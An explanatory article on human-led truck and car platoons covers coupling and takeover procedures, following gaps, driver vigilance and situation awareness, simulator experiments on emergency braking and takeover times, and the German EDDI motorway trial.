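# Human vigilance and authority in convoys led by a human driver and followed by automated vehicles

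## How human-led convoys work and what their drivers must watch

A platoon is two or more road vehicles that travel close together, each one behind using sensors and a radio link to follow the one in front automatically. "Convoy" is the looser everyday word. In a human-led platoon, a person called the lead driver drives the first vehicle, and automation does some or all of the driving in the rest. A following vehicle may have a follower driver, who sits at the wheel and steers, supervises or does something else. An unmanned follower is built to run with nobody in the driver's seat, although a safety attendant often sits there in trials.

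European truck makers and governments took up platooning in the 1990s, largely to save fuel, because a truck driving close behind another meets less air resistance. The saving has been smaller on real roads. National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) reports that three trucks driving 0.8 seconds apart on English motorways used only 0.5 per cent less fuel than the same trucks on ordinary adaptive cruise control, mainly because they had to split up before most junctions. The other attraction is labour. *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz et al., 2022), a document from the European project ENSEMBLE, lists driver productivity and the shortage of drivers as reasons to build platoons whose following trucks drive themselves. Getting that benefit requires working out what the people in a platoon are still needed for, whether a person with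 little to do stays alert enough to do it, and who may command or stop the vehicles.

### How a following vehicle keeps its place

The automated vehicles in a convoy build on adaptive cruise control, which many ordinary cars and trucks already have. A radar at the front measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast that distance is changing. A computer then works the accelerator and brakes to hold a chosen time gap, which is the distance divided by the speed, in seconds. Some systems add a camera, or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *All Aboard the Robotic Road Train* (Coelingh and Solyom, 2012) describes the test cars of SARTRE, a European project that ran from 2009 to 2012. The cars had three laser beams for the nearest 8 metres, a radar for ranges up to 200 metres, and a camera that tracked the sideways movement of the vehicle in front.

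Radar registers braking only after the vehicle ahead has begun to slow, which matters at close range. In a line of five trucks, each one reacts a little late to the one ahead, and the delays add up, so the last truck has to brake much harder than the first. Engineers call this string instability. Radio remedies it by sending a message to all the following vehicles at once when the lead driver brakes, so that they slow together. In SARTRE, a computer in the lead vehicle continuously sent targets for acceleration and path curvature, a method Coelingh and Solyom compare to dropping bread crumbs. Each following vehicle tracked those targets while its own sensors kept it from coming too close to its neighbour.

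A convoy's stability depends on how its controllers are tuned as well as on hardware. In *Challenges of Platooning on Public Motorways*, Bergenhem, Huang and colleagues (2013) simulated a lead vehicle whose speed rose and fell by 3 km/h around 80 km/h, once every 20 seconds. The platoon was unstable with the first controller settings. After adjustment, platoons of up to ten vehicles stayed stable, though only on a flat road without curves. Not every system uses radio in this way. In *Operational and Infrastructure Readiness for Semi-Automated Truck Platoons on Rural Roads*, Log, Eitrheim and colleagues (2023) followed a prototype through northern Norway that used radar and camera, and its trucks kept gaps of two to three seconds.

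Many platoons leave steering to people. The HelmUK drivers steered by hand throughout, with a lane-keeping aid that corrected them only when they were about to cross a line. McAree and Veres point out that steering is harder to automate at short gaps because the vehicle ahead hides the lane markings. A Californian programme in the 1990s solved this by putting magnets in the surface of a dedicated lane, but extending the system would have meant rebuilding every other road. SARTRE's engineers instead had each car copy the path of the lead vehicle. On one bend of their Swedish test track, low sun blinded the camera, and the car lost the vehicle ahead and veered out of its lane. The engineers then combined the lead vehicle's estimate of its own path with the radar's measurement of the angle to the vehicle in front. They taped over the windscreens to imitate a blinded camera and drove many laps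 that way.

The following cars tracked the lead vehicle's path, which did not necessarily match the road's. If the lead driver swerved round an obstacle, they swerved too. Presumably they would also have followed the lead vehicle if it had drifted onto the hard shoulder.

### From coupling to takeover

Coupling is the start of automated following between two vehicles. In SARTRE, a driver who wanted to join sent a request to the lead vehicle, received a confirmation and approached from behind. The driver then switched on a mode in which the car controlled its speed while the driver kept steering. The automation took over steering only after the car had settled at its following distance, and a display and a spoken message announced the change. According to Coelingh and Solyom, the handover was staged to keep the driver's attention on traffic during the approach, and because a driver should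 never be unsure who is in control. The manoeuvre is slow, and in simulations by Bergenhem and colleagues, joining from behind took 37 to 48 seconds, with trucks slower than cars.

Designers disagree about whether drivers should have to approve a vehicle joining the convoy. In *Safe Road Trains for Environment*, Larburu, Sanchez and Rodriguez asked 44 people who had followed a truck in a driving simulator, and 86 per cent wanted the driver to acknowledge each change between manual and automatic driving before it began. Under ENSEMBLE's specification, the system accepts or refuses a new member without confirmation from the drivers. Each driver is still responsible for the whole driving task and can leave, but may acquire a follower without having agreed to it.

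During steady following, the automation holds the gaps, and the lead driver has to manage a line of vehicles much longer than one truck. SARTRE's engineers calculated that at 90 km/h a platoon of more than about ten vehicles would block other traffic from reaching the exits. Traffic joining the road is a bigger problem. The HelmUK route had 60 junctions, counting both directions, and the safety assessors accepted only six of them for platooning. The drivers opened the gaps before each of the others and closed them afterwards, coordinating by headset. The assessors thought this could not be left to a driver's judgement on the spot, because at most junctions it would be too late to make more room by the time the drivers could decide they needed it. A lead driver therefore has to look further ahead than the driver of a single truck, and for some hazards the decision has to be made in a route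 plan before the journey.

A cut-in happens when another road user enters the gap between two vehicles in the convoy. The following vehicle should detect this and drop back. In HelmUK the radar did this for cars and larger vehicles, but independent track tests showed that detection was not reliable enough, above all for motorcycles. The organisers therefore made the drivers responsible for managing cut-ins and treated the automatic response as a backup. This left the follower drivers watching for a rare event, 19 metres behind the trailer in front, while the system handled the frequent and easy part of the work.

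Decoupling reverses the sequence, so the automation first widens the gap and then returns control. Bergenhem and colleagues found that an orderly dissolution took 53 to 57 seconds in simulation. Larburu and colleagues distinguish planned takeovers, in which a driver resumes manual control in order to leave, from unplanned ones, in which the driver resumes it because something has failed. A planned takeover gives the driver most of a minute to put down a book and look around. In an unplanned one, the driver's hands may be off the wheel and feet away from the pedals while the gap is still short. SARTRE's designers saw that handing over control might then be more dangerous than keeping it automatic, and they listed deciding when a vehicle should stay under automatic control as an open problem.

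### Why the follower driver cannot be the emergency brake

Suppose two trucks travel 9 metres apart at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, which gives a time gap of 0.41 seconds. The driver of the first truck brakes hard. The second truck has equally good brakes but no automation, and its driver needs one second to notice, move a foot and press the pedal.

Once its brakes are on, each truck needs the same distance to stop, equal to the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. But the second truck travels an extra 22.2 metres at full speed before it starts braking, so it needs a gap of at least 22.2 metres and has only 9. If both trucks decelerate at 6 metres per second squared, the gap has shrunk to 6 metres when the second truck starts braking, and the truck ahead is already 6 metres per second slower. Both then slow at the same rate, so the difference in speed stays constant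 and the second truck hits the trailer one second later. The impact occurs at a relative speed of about 22 km/h, even though the second driver made no mistake.

When two trucks with equal brakes stop hard from speed, the second avoids hitting the first only if its braking delay is shorter than the time gap between them. The deceleration affects how hard they collide, but not the gap they need. *Driver Psychology during Automated Platooning* (Heikoop, 2017) puts the shortest platoon gaps at about 0.3 seconds. This is shorter than human reaction time, so a human driver in the second truck could not brake in time, however alert or well trained. Automation that starts the second truck's brakes a tenth of a second after the first's needs a gap of only 2.2 metres.

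The trucks may not brake equally hard. If the first truck slows at 6 metres per second squared and the second at only 5, the second needs 8.2 metres more to stop from 80 km/h, which uses up nearly the whole gap even if both start braking at the same moment. HelmUK's planners had hoped for a gap of 0.5 seconds, but the brakes of real articulated trucks varied so much that the manufacturer, DAF, would vouch only for 0.8. A further device compared the trucks' weights and lengthened the gap to as much as 1.4 seconds when a full truck followed an empty one.

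ENSEMBLE's engineers reached a similar conclusion by considering the driver's role. They had first specified a gap of 0.8 seconds with the driver responsible. A safety analysis placed that combination in the most demanding class of the car industry's functional-safety standard, which no system ready for early sale could meet. Willemsen and colleagues therefore offer two designs. One uses gaps of around 1.5 seconds, which give the driver time to react, and the other uses gaps of roughly 0.3 to 1.2 seconds on a dry road and does not rely on the driver. HelmUK, which used a 0.8-second gap with a driver in every cab, does not fit neatly into either. Its trucks did their own emergency braking, with a second radar as backup, while the drivers steered and kept watch. Drivers can still be useful at that distance, provided that the system does not depend on them to brake.

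### Three ways to crew the following vehicles

Platoons differ most in what they require of the driver in a following vehicle. The oldest arrangement keeps an alert driver in every cab. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (2023) identifies Chauffeur I, a European project of the late 1990s, as the first study of truck platooning. The project coupled two heavy trucks with what its engineers called an "Electronic Tow Bar", which cut fuel consumption by 21 per cent when the trucks drove 10 metres apart on a level test track. Chauffeur II worked on driver assistance to make shorter distances safe. The German project KONVOI then ran four trucks, with drivers on board, in ordinary motorway traffic and studied the law and economics as well as the engineering. HelmUK and ENSEMBLE's 1.5-second design also keep an alert driver in every cab. In this arrangement,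 the following driver gains a steadier gap and gives up little, but the employer saves no wages.

SARTRE aimed to let people in the following vehicles use the telephone, work or relax. SARTRE's *Periodic Report Summary 2* describes a demonstration platoon of a lead truck, a second truck and three cars, which ran on test tracks and public motorways. The project gave much of the responsibility to the lead driver, who had to be a professional truck or bus driver with extra training in leading a platoon. This driver chose the speed and lane and dealt with external problems such as congestion, a stranded car or an obstruction.

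AutoSpeed's *Vehicle platooning*, a text supplied by the engineering company Ricardo, describes a separate procedure for problems inside the platoon. If a fault seemed to be developing, the system widened the gaps and warned the follower drivers to be ready. Follower drivers could resume control at any time using the vehicle's own controls, and vibrators in the seat told them when they had to act immediately, for instance when another car had pushed into the line. If a follower driver did not respond, the lead driver was to deal with it and, as a last resort, could stop the whole platoon on the hard shoulder. This assumed that the road had a hard shoulder and that the lead driver could attend to an unresponsive driver four vehicles back while driving a truck at 90 km/h.

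These rules divide authority, meaning the power to command, refuse or stop what a vehicle does. SARTRE's lead driver had authority over the path and speed of every vehicle, and each follower driver had the authority to leave the convoy. The law decides who is held responsible when something goes wrong, and that may not be the person who had authority.

In the third arrangement the following vehicles are unmanned. ENSEMBLE specified, but did not build, a platoon in which one driver leads automated trucks along selected motorways from one freight hub to another. Willemsen and colleagues compare the lead driver to the driver of a single "long truck", who must guide it through traffic and obey the rules of the road but is not responsible for the operational and functional safety of the whole platoon. The comparison fits lane changes better than failures, because a platoon, unlike a single truck,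 can split. If a car cuts in and splits the platoon, the trucks behind the break may be unable to drive on without a leader. They have no driver aboard to alert, so they would then have to find a parking area, pull onto the hard shoulder or, failing both, stop in the lane.

The usual scale for such differences comes from SAE International, the engineering association, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. At Level 1 the system controls either speed or steering. Log and colleagues place following trucks whose drivers steer at this level. At Level 2 the system controls both, and a person must supervise constantly. The *Final Report Summary* of HFauto, a European research project on automated driving, describes these drivers as monitoring the automation. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over on request. SARTRE's follower drivers come closest to this, although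 the project predates the scale. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its permitted conditions. For an unmanned follower, those conditions can include having a human-driven truck in front, so the vehicle may stop qualifying as Level 4 within seconds of losing its platoon.

### What watching does to people

Every arrangement with a person in a following cab depends on that person's vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied vigilance during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described a two-hour test in which people watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double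 step, which it did twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

A follower driver's task is most like watching a blank dial when the automation does everything and the driver sees little but a trailer door. A motorway offers more to look at than a dial, and a driver who steers has something to do. Coelingh and Solyom observed that people in their own test cars began alert and ready to take over, but relaxed within a few minutes and stopped paying attention to the road. This is the developers' impression, without numbers, but it was also the intended result in SARTRE, which was meant to free follower drivers from watching the road.

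Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's mental and physical capacity, and Larburu and colleagues warn that it can be too low as well as too high. Low workload over a long drive can bring on passive fatigue, which comes from having little to do rather than from sustained effort. However, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that people doing watchkeeping tasks report high workload, which suggests that telling a bored driver to concentrate adds strain of its own. HelmUK's drivers, who steered, reported only a very small increase in workload from platooning.

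A driver can be awake but unprepared if they lack situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on around them, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A follower driver needs to know whether a car alongside may move into the gap and which mode their own vehicle is in. A driver who looks up from a phone when the seat vibrates may see the road within a second but need much longer to work out why the vibration started. How much situation awareness follower drivers lose has to be measured in experiments.

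Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people tend to have to take over from automation at bad moments. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. She cited Mackworth's work to show that people are poor at watching machines. They must also step in when the situation is least ordinary, with skills that have faded without practice. Platoons fit her account closely. A follower driver does nothing while the radio works and the gap is empty, but must act when a link has failed or another car has cut in a few metres ahead.

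Steering, braking and reading traffic keep the lead driver's skills in use and attention on the road, which is an advantage over a person who only supervises. But this advantage is limited to the road ahead. The lead driver must rely on mirrors, a display or the radio to learn about the gap between the third and fourth vehicles, a motorcycle slipping into it, or a follower driver who has fallen asleep, and may not learn of them at all. Such events are rare, and watching for them is another vigilance task that the lead driver must do while driving.

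## Simulator experiments on drivers in following vehicles

Most of what researchers know about drivers in platoons comes from simulators, because it would be too dangerous to disable the automation of a real truck a few metres behind another to see how its driver reacts. The driver sits in a real or partial cab facing screens that show the road, and some simulators also tilt and shake the cab. Every participant can meet the same emergency at the same point in the drive, and a crash injures nobody. Because participants know they can't be hurt, the experiments are better for comparing the safety of two arrangements than for predicting how many people would crash on a real road.

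### A failure that half the drivers did not correct

In the 1990s, engineers were planning automated highways on which every car would drive itself, including the first car in each platoon. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Driver's Response to an Automated Highway System with Reduced Capability* (1996) describes an early simulator test of how well people could take back steering, speed control or both when the highway could no longer provide them.

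In *Automatisch rijden*, a Dutch lecture on people and automated driving, Dick de Waard describes an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 1999. In a series of simulator rides, twenty people drove normally, followed in an automated platoon with time gaps of 1 second and 0.25 seconds, and rode in the automated car at the front of a platoon. In one ride the automation malfunctioned, and the driver had to take over speed control to keep the car from coming within 0.1 metres of the vehicle ahead. Half of the drivers took over, and the other half did not respond at all.

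With only twenty participants, the true share of people who would fail to respond could be anywhere between about 27 and 73 per cent. Participants were in the front car when the emergency happened, so the experiment did not directly measure drivers in following vehicles, who would have had less room and a poorer view. Because the front car drove itself, the result applies best to people who are passengers in an automated car, not to human lead drivers.

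De Waard and his colleagues interpreted their result as an example of complacency, the tendency to check a machine less once it seems to work. Their participants were less activated and made less mental effort in the automated rides than when driving normally. Another explanation is that the failure was hard to recognise. On a highway where cars normally travel a quarter of a second apart, a car that keeps closing on the one ahead may seem to be working normally until very late. The researchers concluded that a driver who must step in after a failure should not have a passive role, and that the failure should be conspicuous.

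### Steering ten metres behind a trailer

One way to keep the driver of a following vehicle active is to let them steer. Researchers at the Swedish Road and Transport Research Institute tested this with 24 truck drivers, all men, who mostly drove regional or long-distance routes. Each drove a simulator with a moving cab for 45 minutes in each of three conditions. In the first, he steered while ordinary cruise control held 82 km/h, with no platoon ahead. In the second, he steered while his truck controlled its own speed and followed another truck at 10 metres, a time gap of 0.44 seconds. In the third, the truck also steered itself, and he had nothing to do.

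The drivers reported the highest workload in the second condition, in which the automation did half of the job. On a questionnaire covering attention, visual demand, time pressure and stress, they rated this condition clearly more demanding than full automation. They also rated it more demanding than ordinary cruise control, but this difference was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance, both on this questionnaire and on a second one. An objective test, in which drivers responded to signals at the edge of their vision, showed no difference between the three conditions. The evidence that partial automation is the most demanding is therefore suggestive and based on drivers' own reports.

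The steering data help to explain their answers. With partial automation, the drivers reversed the steering wheel about eight more times a minute than with cruise control, and their trucks still wandered more within the lane. A driver normally steers by looking well down the road and correcting early. At 10 metres, the trailer ahead hides most of that view, and earlier research found that people steer less accurately and move the wheel more when the vehicle ahead is 15 metres away or closer. The automation took over the easier task, holding a speed, and made steering harder. A longer gap may also be why HelmUK's drivers, who steered 19 metres behind the next trailer, noticed only a very small increase in workload. The German KONVOI project likewise found no important difference between truck drivers' workload in automated convoys and in ordinary ones.

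Sleepiness followed a different pattern. Drivers rated themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep), and full automation raised their ratings by an average of 1.4 points compared with cruise control. Ratings rose significantly during both automated drives but not during the drive with cruise control. Having to steer slowed the rise but did not prevent it. A follower driver who steers can therefore be both busier and sleepier than one driving alone, which fits the finding by Warm and his colleagues that monotonous work can be demanding.

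The cause of this sleepiness is uncertain for two reasons. The simulator always presented light traffic first, then heavy traffic, then heavy traffic in fog, so the drivers' greater sleepiness in the fog may reflect the time they had already spent driving, the extra work of traffic and weather, or both. Drivers also had a trailer in front of them only in the automated conditions, and looking at its door for 45 minutes might have made them drowsy even if they had controlled the speed themselves.

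The drivers trusted and liked both kinds of platooning less than cruise control, but rated their own situation awareness higher while platooning. Nobody tested whether these ratings were accurate, but the researchers suspected they were not, because several experiments with automated cars had found drivers less prepared for sudden events. If so, follower drivers' own ratings are a poor measure of their awareness of the traffic.

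### Watching for red cars

In *Effects of platooning on signal-detection performance, workload, and stress* (2017), Daniël Heikoop and three colleagues studied 22 participants in a simulated, fully automated platoon. Each participant made three 40-minute runs. Their car was the third of five, travelling at 120 km/h about 0.3 seconds behind the car ahead, and it steered, accelerated and braked by itself. In one run they only had to monitor the road, in another they could do whatever they liked, and in the third they had to report every red car.

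When asked to look for red cars, the drivers found 94.7 per cent of them and gave false alarms only 0.8 per cent of the time. They did much better than Mackworth's observers, probably in large part because the signals were easier to see. The double step of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment, while a red car is large and usually stays in view for some seconds. The result shows that people can keep looking at the road for 40 minutes from inside a platoon. It is weaker evidence that they would notice something subtle, such as a gap that is slowly closing, or an event that nobody had told them to expect.

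Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues (2018) report in *Effects of mental demands on situation awareness during platooning* that the same people detected only about 40 per cent of the red cars when they could do as they liked. Many ate their lunch or used their phones. They also found this run less distressing than the other two. Participants could evidently keep watch, but they found it unpleasant, and many stopped when the instructions let them. An operator who wants a follower driver to watch the road will have to make it part of the job and accept that this makes the job more stressful.

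The 2018 experiment tested the effect of keeping a driver's mind busy while leaving the eyes free. Its 33 participants, recruited on a university campus, again made three 40-minute runs in the middle of a five-car platoon. In the most demanding run, they heard a consonant every 15 seconds and had to repeat the one from two letters earlier (a 2-back task). In another run this task was optional, and in the third there was none. In alternating two-minute periods, the participants said aloud whatever they were thinking, and the researchers analysed which topics came up and how they were connected.

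As the memory task became more demanding, participants talked more about letters and less about cars, looking and overtaking. They rated the mental demand of the hardest run at 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. Heikoop and colleagues concluded that mental tasks reduce situation awareness even when they don't occupy the eyes. But participants had to both repeat the letters and describe the traffic aloud, so someone rehearsing letters may have noticed an overtaking car without mentioning it. The researchers told participants to intervene if a critical situation arose, but they could not do so in the simulator, so the experiment could not show whether participants responded more slowly when they talked less about the traffic.

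In earlier studies that they review, a task that takes the eyes off the road, such as watching a video, harms takeovers more than a memory task does. In several simulator experiments, drivers with a verbal task even kept their lane better than those without one. A telephone conversation might therefore keep a bored driver in a following vehicle awake but make it harder to anticipate what the car alongside will do.

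### How automatic braking and an alarm prevented crashes

The experiments described so far examine how automation reduces a driver's readiness. The Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017) also measured how automation helps in an emergency. Cooperative adaptive cruise control supplements the radar of adaptive cruise control with a radio link between cars and leaves steering to the driver, so it creates a Level 1 platoon.

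In the first of four experiments, 49 drivers from the Washington area each drove for about 40 minutes at 113 km/h. Each started in the third car in a line of four, and another car later joined just ahead of them. For 37 drivers, the system kept a time gap of 1.1 seconds, while the other 12 kept the same gap themselves using a display. Near the end of some drives, a vehicle overturned ahead of the platoon, out of the driver's sight, and the lead car braked at 1 g (9.8 m/s²), about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A tenth of a second later, the automated cars began to brake at 0.4 g, and a loud series of beeps signalled the driver to take over.

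Five of the 11 manual drivers with usable data hit the car in front, compared with one of the 13 who had the system. That one driver never tried to brake. The agency calculated that such a difference would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, but the test it names, Fisher's exact test, gives about 6 per cent for these counts. The first experiment was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared.

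The two groups pressed the brake pedal at about the same time and equally hard, so the system had not made its drivers quicker. The difference probably arose because the car had already started to slow down. But the comparison was not entirely fair to the manual drivers, because they spent more time looking at the display, which they needed to judge the gap, and the brake lights of the car in front came on 1.9 seconds after it began to slow.

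A third experiment removed both handicaps and tested the alarm separately from the braking. It had 112 new participants in four groups of 28, and the emergency came after 20 minutes. The comparison group now had ordinary adaptive cruise control, which braked at 0.2 g and gave no alarm. Federal Highway Administration researchers measured reaction times from the moment the lead car braked.

| Equipment | Drivers who crashed, out of 28 | Mean reaction time |
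|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adaptive cruise control | 15 | 2.4 seconds |
| Cooperative system, alarm only | 15 | 1.9 seconds |
| Cooperative system, automatic braking only | 14 | 3.0 seconds |
| Cooperative system, alarm and automatic braking | 4 | 2.6 seconds |

Neither the alarm nor the stronger automatic braking helped much alone. Drivers with only the alarm reacted half a second sooner than those with ordinary cruise control, but their cars had not slowed in the meantime and just as many crashed. The braking gave drivers more time, but those who had it without an alarm lost that time by reacting later than anyone else, and three of them never reacted.

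The drivers could not leave the stop to the automation and had to add braking of their own. From 113 km/h, a car braking at 0.4 g needs about 125 metres to stop, while one braking at 1 g needs about 50. The agency's researchers suggest that people who felt firm braking may have trusted the car to complete the stop, whereas those with ordinary cruise control could feel that 0.2 g was not enough. The experiment did not test this directly. If the researchers are right, stronger automatic braking can make drivers slower to brake unless something also alerts them that they need to.

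The fourth experiment supports this reading. It put 99 people in a simpler simulator with 0.4 g braking and no alarm, at gaps of either 0.6 or 1.1 seconds. The probability of a crash was 0.61 at the longer gap and 0.82 at the shorter one, even though drivers at the shorter gap braked sooner. Whether drivers preferred to follow closely or at a distance made no significant difference. The probability at the longer gap is fairly near the 0.50 found in the third experiment, where 14 of the 28 drivers who had braking without an alarm crashed, and the probability at the shorter gap is well above it. Both are far above the 0.14 for drivers who had braking and an alarm.

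In the second experiment, drivers joined a platoon from a ramp. Those whose cars controlled speed automatically during the merge had no collisions and used less road than the others. As in the emergency, automation helped by doing a well-defined part of the task earlier or more accurately than a person could. Drivers who heard an alarm still took an average of 1.9 seconds or more to react, several times longer than the gaps in the closest platoons.

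### Taking back control of a truck

Most takeovers in a commercial platoon should be routine, as when a truck approaches its exit. In *Taking Back the Wheel*, Zhang (2021) measured how long takeovers take when they are not urgent. Twenty-two professional truck drivers, with an average of 28 years of experience, sat in a DAF cab on a moving platform in the Netherlands. Their truck controlled its own speed and steering as it followed another at 80 km/h with a gap of 0.8 seconds. After some minutes, a sound and a text message asked them to take over, and they pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready.

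Drivers took an average of 4.45 seconds to take over. The fastest takeover lasted 1.75 seconds and the slowest 11.31, and 95 per cent were complete within 8.5 seconds. Drivers who had been watching the road were about three seconds faster than those who had been using a tablet or resting with their eyes closed.

Zhang used video to measure how long drivers took to start moving their hands and how long they then took to press the button. Drivers with a tablet started moving about as promptly as those watching the road, but then needed 4.6 seconds to put the tablet away and reach the button, compared with 1.7 seconds for drivers with empty hands. Drivers with their eyes closed were slower to start moving, taking 1.9 seconds on average, probably because they could hear the request but not see it. One appeared to have fallen asleep and seemed confused for the first few seconds. These drivers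 had closed their eyes for only eight minutes, so a driver who had slept for an hour might take much longer.

At 80 km/h a truck covers about 190 metres in 8.5 seconds, more than ten times the gap to the truck in front. The automation must therefore keep driving safely for that long after it signals the driver to take over. It can do so before a planned exit, but perhaps not after its radar has failed.

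Drivers took time to settle into manual driving after pressing the button. During the first ten seconds, the trucks wandered more within their lane than later, whatever the driver had been doing before. The drivers also let the gap grow for more than a minute, until it settled at about 2.7 seconds. They evidently did not want to drive manually with a 0.8-second gap, which supports SARTRE's practice of widening the gap before returning control.

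In two further runs, the lead truck braked three seconds after the takeover. Every driver braked in time, after 1.07 seconds on average, and those who had been using the tablet did not do significantly worse than those who had been watching the road. But the test was gentle, because the lead truck braked for only two seconds and slowed by 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A driver who copies that braking 1.07 seconds later loses 10.7 metres of the gap, which was about 18 metres at the takeover. If the lead truck had braked to a standstill from 80 km/h, the same delay would have shortened the gap by nearly 24 metres, and a driver who had not yet widened the gap would have hit the truck.

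### Why the results differ

The instructions given to participants account for much of the disagreement over whether people in platoons stay attentive. Heikoop's participants found nearly all the red cars when asked to and fewer than half when they did not have to. The American researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged other activities, and drivers with cooperative cruise control were more likely than manual drivers to turn on the radio or otherwise amuse themselves (estimated probabilities of 0.52 and 0.36). This may have helped them stay alert. Pupil size, a rough indicator of alertness, fell during the drive in every group, but the researchers found no sign that it fell further with automation, though their measurements were noisy. The Swedish truck drivers, who had full automation and no task to occupy them, did become sleepier.

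Long drives should make matters worse, but these experiments don't show by how much. Zhang's drivers spent four or eight minutes under automation before each takeover, which is hardly long enough to get bored. The Swedish drives lasted 45 minutes. Heikoop's participants spent two hours in the platoon, with breaks between runs, and their average heart rate fell from the first run to the third. In the American experiments, one of 13 drivers with the full system crashed after almost 40 minutes, and four of 28 crashed after 20. The crash rate was no higher after the longer drive, but the groups are too small to rule out an effect. All of these drives were much shorter than the four and a half hours that European rules allow a truck driver to drive before taking a break.

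Failures also differ in whether the driver is warned. In an announced failure, the automation detects that it can no longer do its job and warns the driver. In a silent failure, it carries on or stops working without a warning, and the driver has to notice from the vehicle's behaviour. The first American experiment included an announced failure. Twelve drivers heard beeps when their cars lost both the radio link and the radar's track of the car ahead, and they had to slow down themselves as the cars in front braked from 113 to 89 km/h. All of them avoided a collision, whereas half of the participants in de Waard's experiment did nothing.

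Those two experiments also differed in their gaps, vehicles and emergencies, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the warning alone. The third American experiment isolates the warning's effect, because its two groups with automatic braking had the same cars and the same emergency. Adding an alarm cut crashes from 14 to four.

Experiments with cars at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden support the same conclusion. In the first, drivers were supposed to supervise an assisted-driving system, which gave no prompt when a hazard appeared. A third of them responded late or not at all, and crashed. Making them keep their hands on the wheel did not help. In a second experiment, drivers did not have to supervise the automation, but it prompted them to take over shortly before the hazard came into view, and all of them did. A timely request apparently helped these drivers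 more than an instruction to keep watching.

This favours designs that warn the driver, but a system can only warn of failures it detects. An alarm can sound when the radar loses its target, but there may be no warning when the radar locks onto the wrong vehicle or the software misjudges how fast the gap is closing. Such silent failures are the main reason for having a person watch the automation, and people in these experiments handled them worst. De Waard and his colleagues advised designers to make every failure conspicuous, which does not solve the problem of failures the system cannot detect.

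Surprise also affects how drivers take over. Each participant in the American emergencies encountered one unexpected crash. Zhang's drivers practised joining and leaving the platoon at least three times and then made several takeovers, so they knew what the request meant and were probably waiting for it. In her review of 129 studies of automated driving, average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to 20 seconds. Drivers take over faster in urgent situations, but they may only be grabbing the wheel before they understand what is happening.

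Finally, a simulator can distort the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Before their experiments, the American team asked six colleagues to follow a vehicle on a real road and then in the simulator. In the simulator, the colleagues stayed about 1.3 times as far back as on the road, as though the vehicle ahead looked too close. The team had to shrink the simulated vehicles to 75 per cent of their proper size before people followed as they did on the road.

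Takeovers may also differ between simulators and real roads. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite road studies in which people responded faster than in simulators and became faster over repeated rides. In another road study, drivers took at least 15 seconds after a takeover to look at the road as much as they do in normal driving. For their own experiment, they put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car in Dutch traffic jams, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen, while a hidden driver controlled the car. The assessors could take their eyes off the road until the car asked them to take over, but they generally kept watching the traffic and tried to anticipate problems. They were experts speaking their thoughts aloud on a short ride, so they were especially likely to stay attentive.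 Bazilinskyy and colleagues accordingly limit their conclusion to short periods of use.

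## The MAN and DB Schenker trial on Germany's A9 motorway

In 2018, ten professional truck drivers drove a two-truck platoon in ordinary traffic on the A9 motorway between Munich and Nuremberg, with the second truck 15 metres behind the first. The project was called EDDI, short for the German for "electronic drawbar – digital innovation". The truck maker MAN built the system, and DB Schenker, then the logistics arm of the railway company Deutsche Bahn, ran the trucks between two of its depots. Researchers at Hochschule Fresenius, a private university, studied the drivers. *Acceptance of truck platooning by professional drivers on German highways* (Castritius, Hecht and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial as the first test of Level 2 truck platooning with professional drivers in real traffic.

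The ten drivers were volunteers from the same transport company, with an average of 14 years' experience. Each received about 50 hours of training: ten on general driving safety, ten of theory, ten on a test track and twenty on the motorway. Few commercial operators would train every driver for so long, so the results come from drivers who knew the system unusually well.

### Who could start and stop the platoon

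The trucks drove at no more than 80 km/h, a speed at which a 15-metre gap is about 0.7 seconds. The rear truck steered, accelerated and braked by itself, but its driver had to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the traffic. The lead driver steered but had to use adaptive cruise control, which kept the truck at least 50 metres from the vehicle ahead, according to the project's summary report, Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI Elektronische Deichsel* (2019). This helped the lead driver control speed and perhaps left them some attention for the truck behind.

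To couple the trucks, the follower driver sent a request to the lead truck. The lead driver could accept or refuse it, and the rear truck began driving itself and closed the gap only after the lead driver accepted. A light strip on the steering wheel glowed blue while the platoon was active and turned red when the follower driver had to take over. A display in each cab showed the truck's position in the platoon, the distance to the other truck in metres, and an error message if the platoon broke up unexpectedly.

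Both drivers had to consent to start a platoon, but either could end it alone. The follower driver could override the automation at any moment. According to MAN Truck & Bus' *EDDI Elektronische Deichsel* (2019), a factsheet on the trial, the lead driver called for decoupling before roadworks. If another vehicle cut in, the platoon dissolved automatically, the gap widened to 50 metres and the follower driver resumed full control. Under ENSEMBLE's specification, by contrast, the lead driver cannot veto a new truck, because the system admits it without asking any driver.

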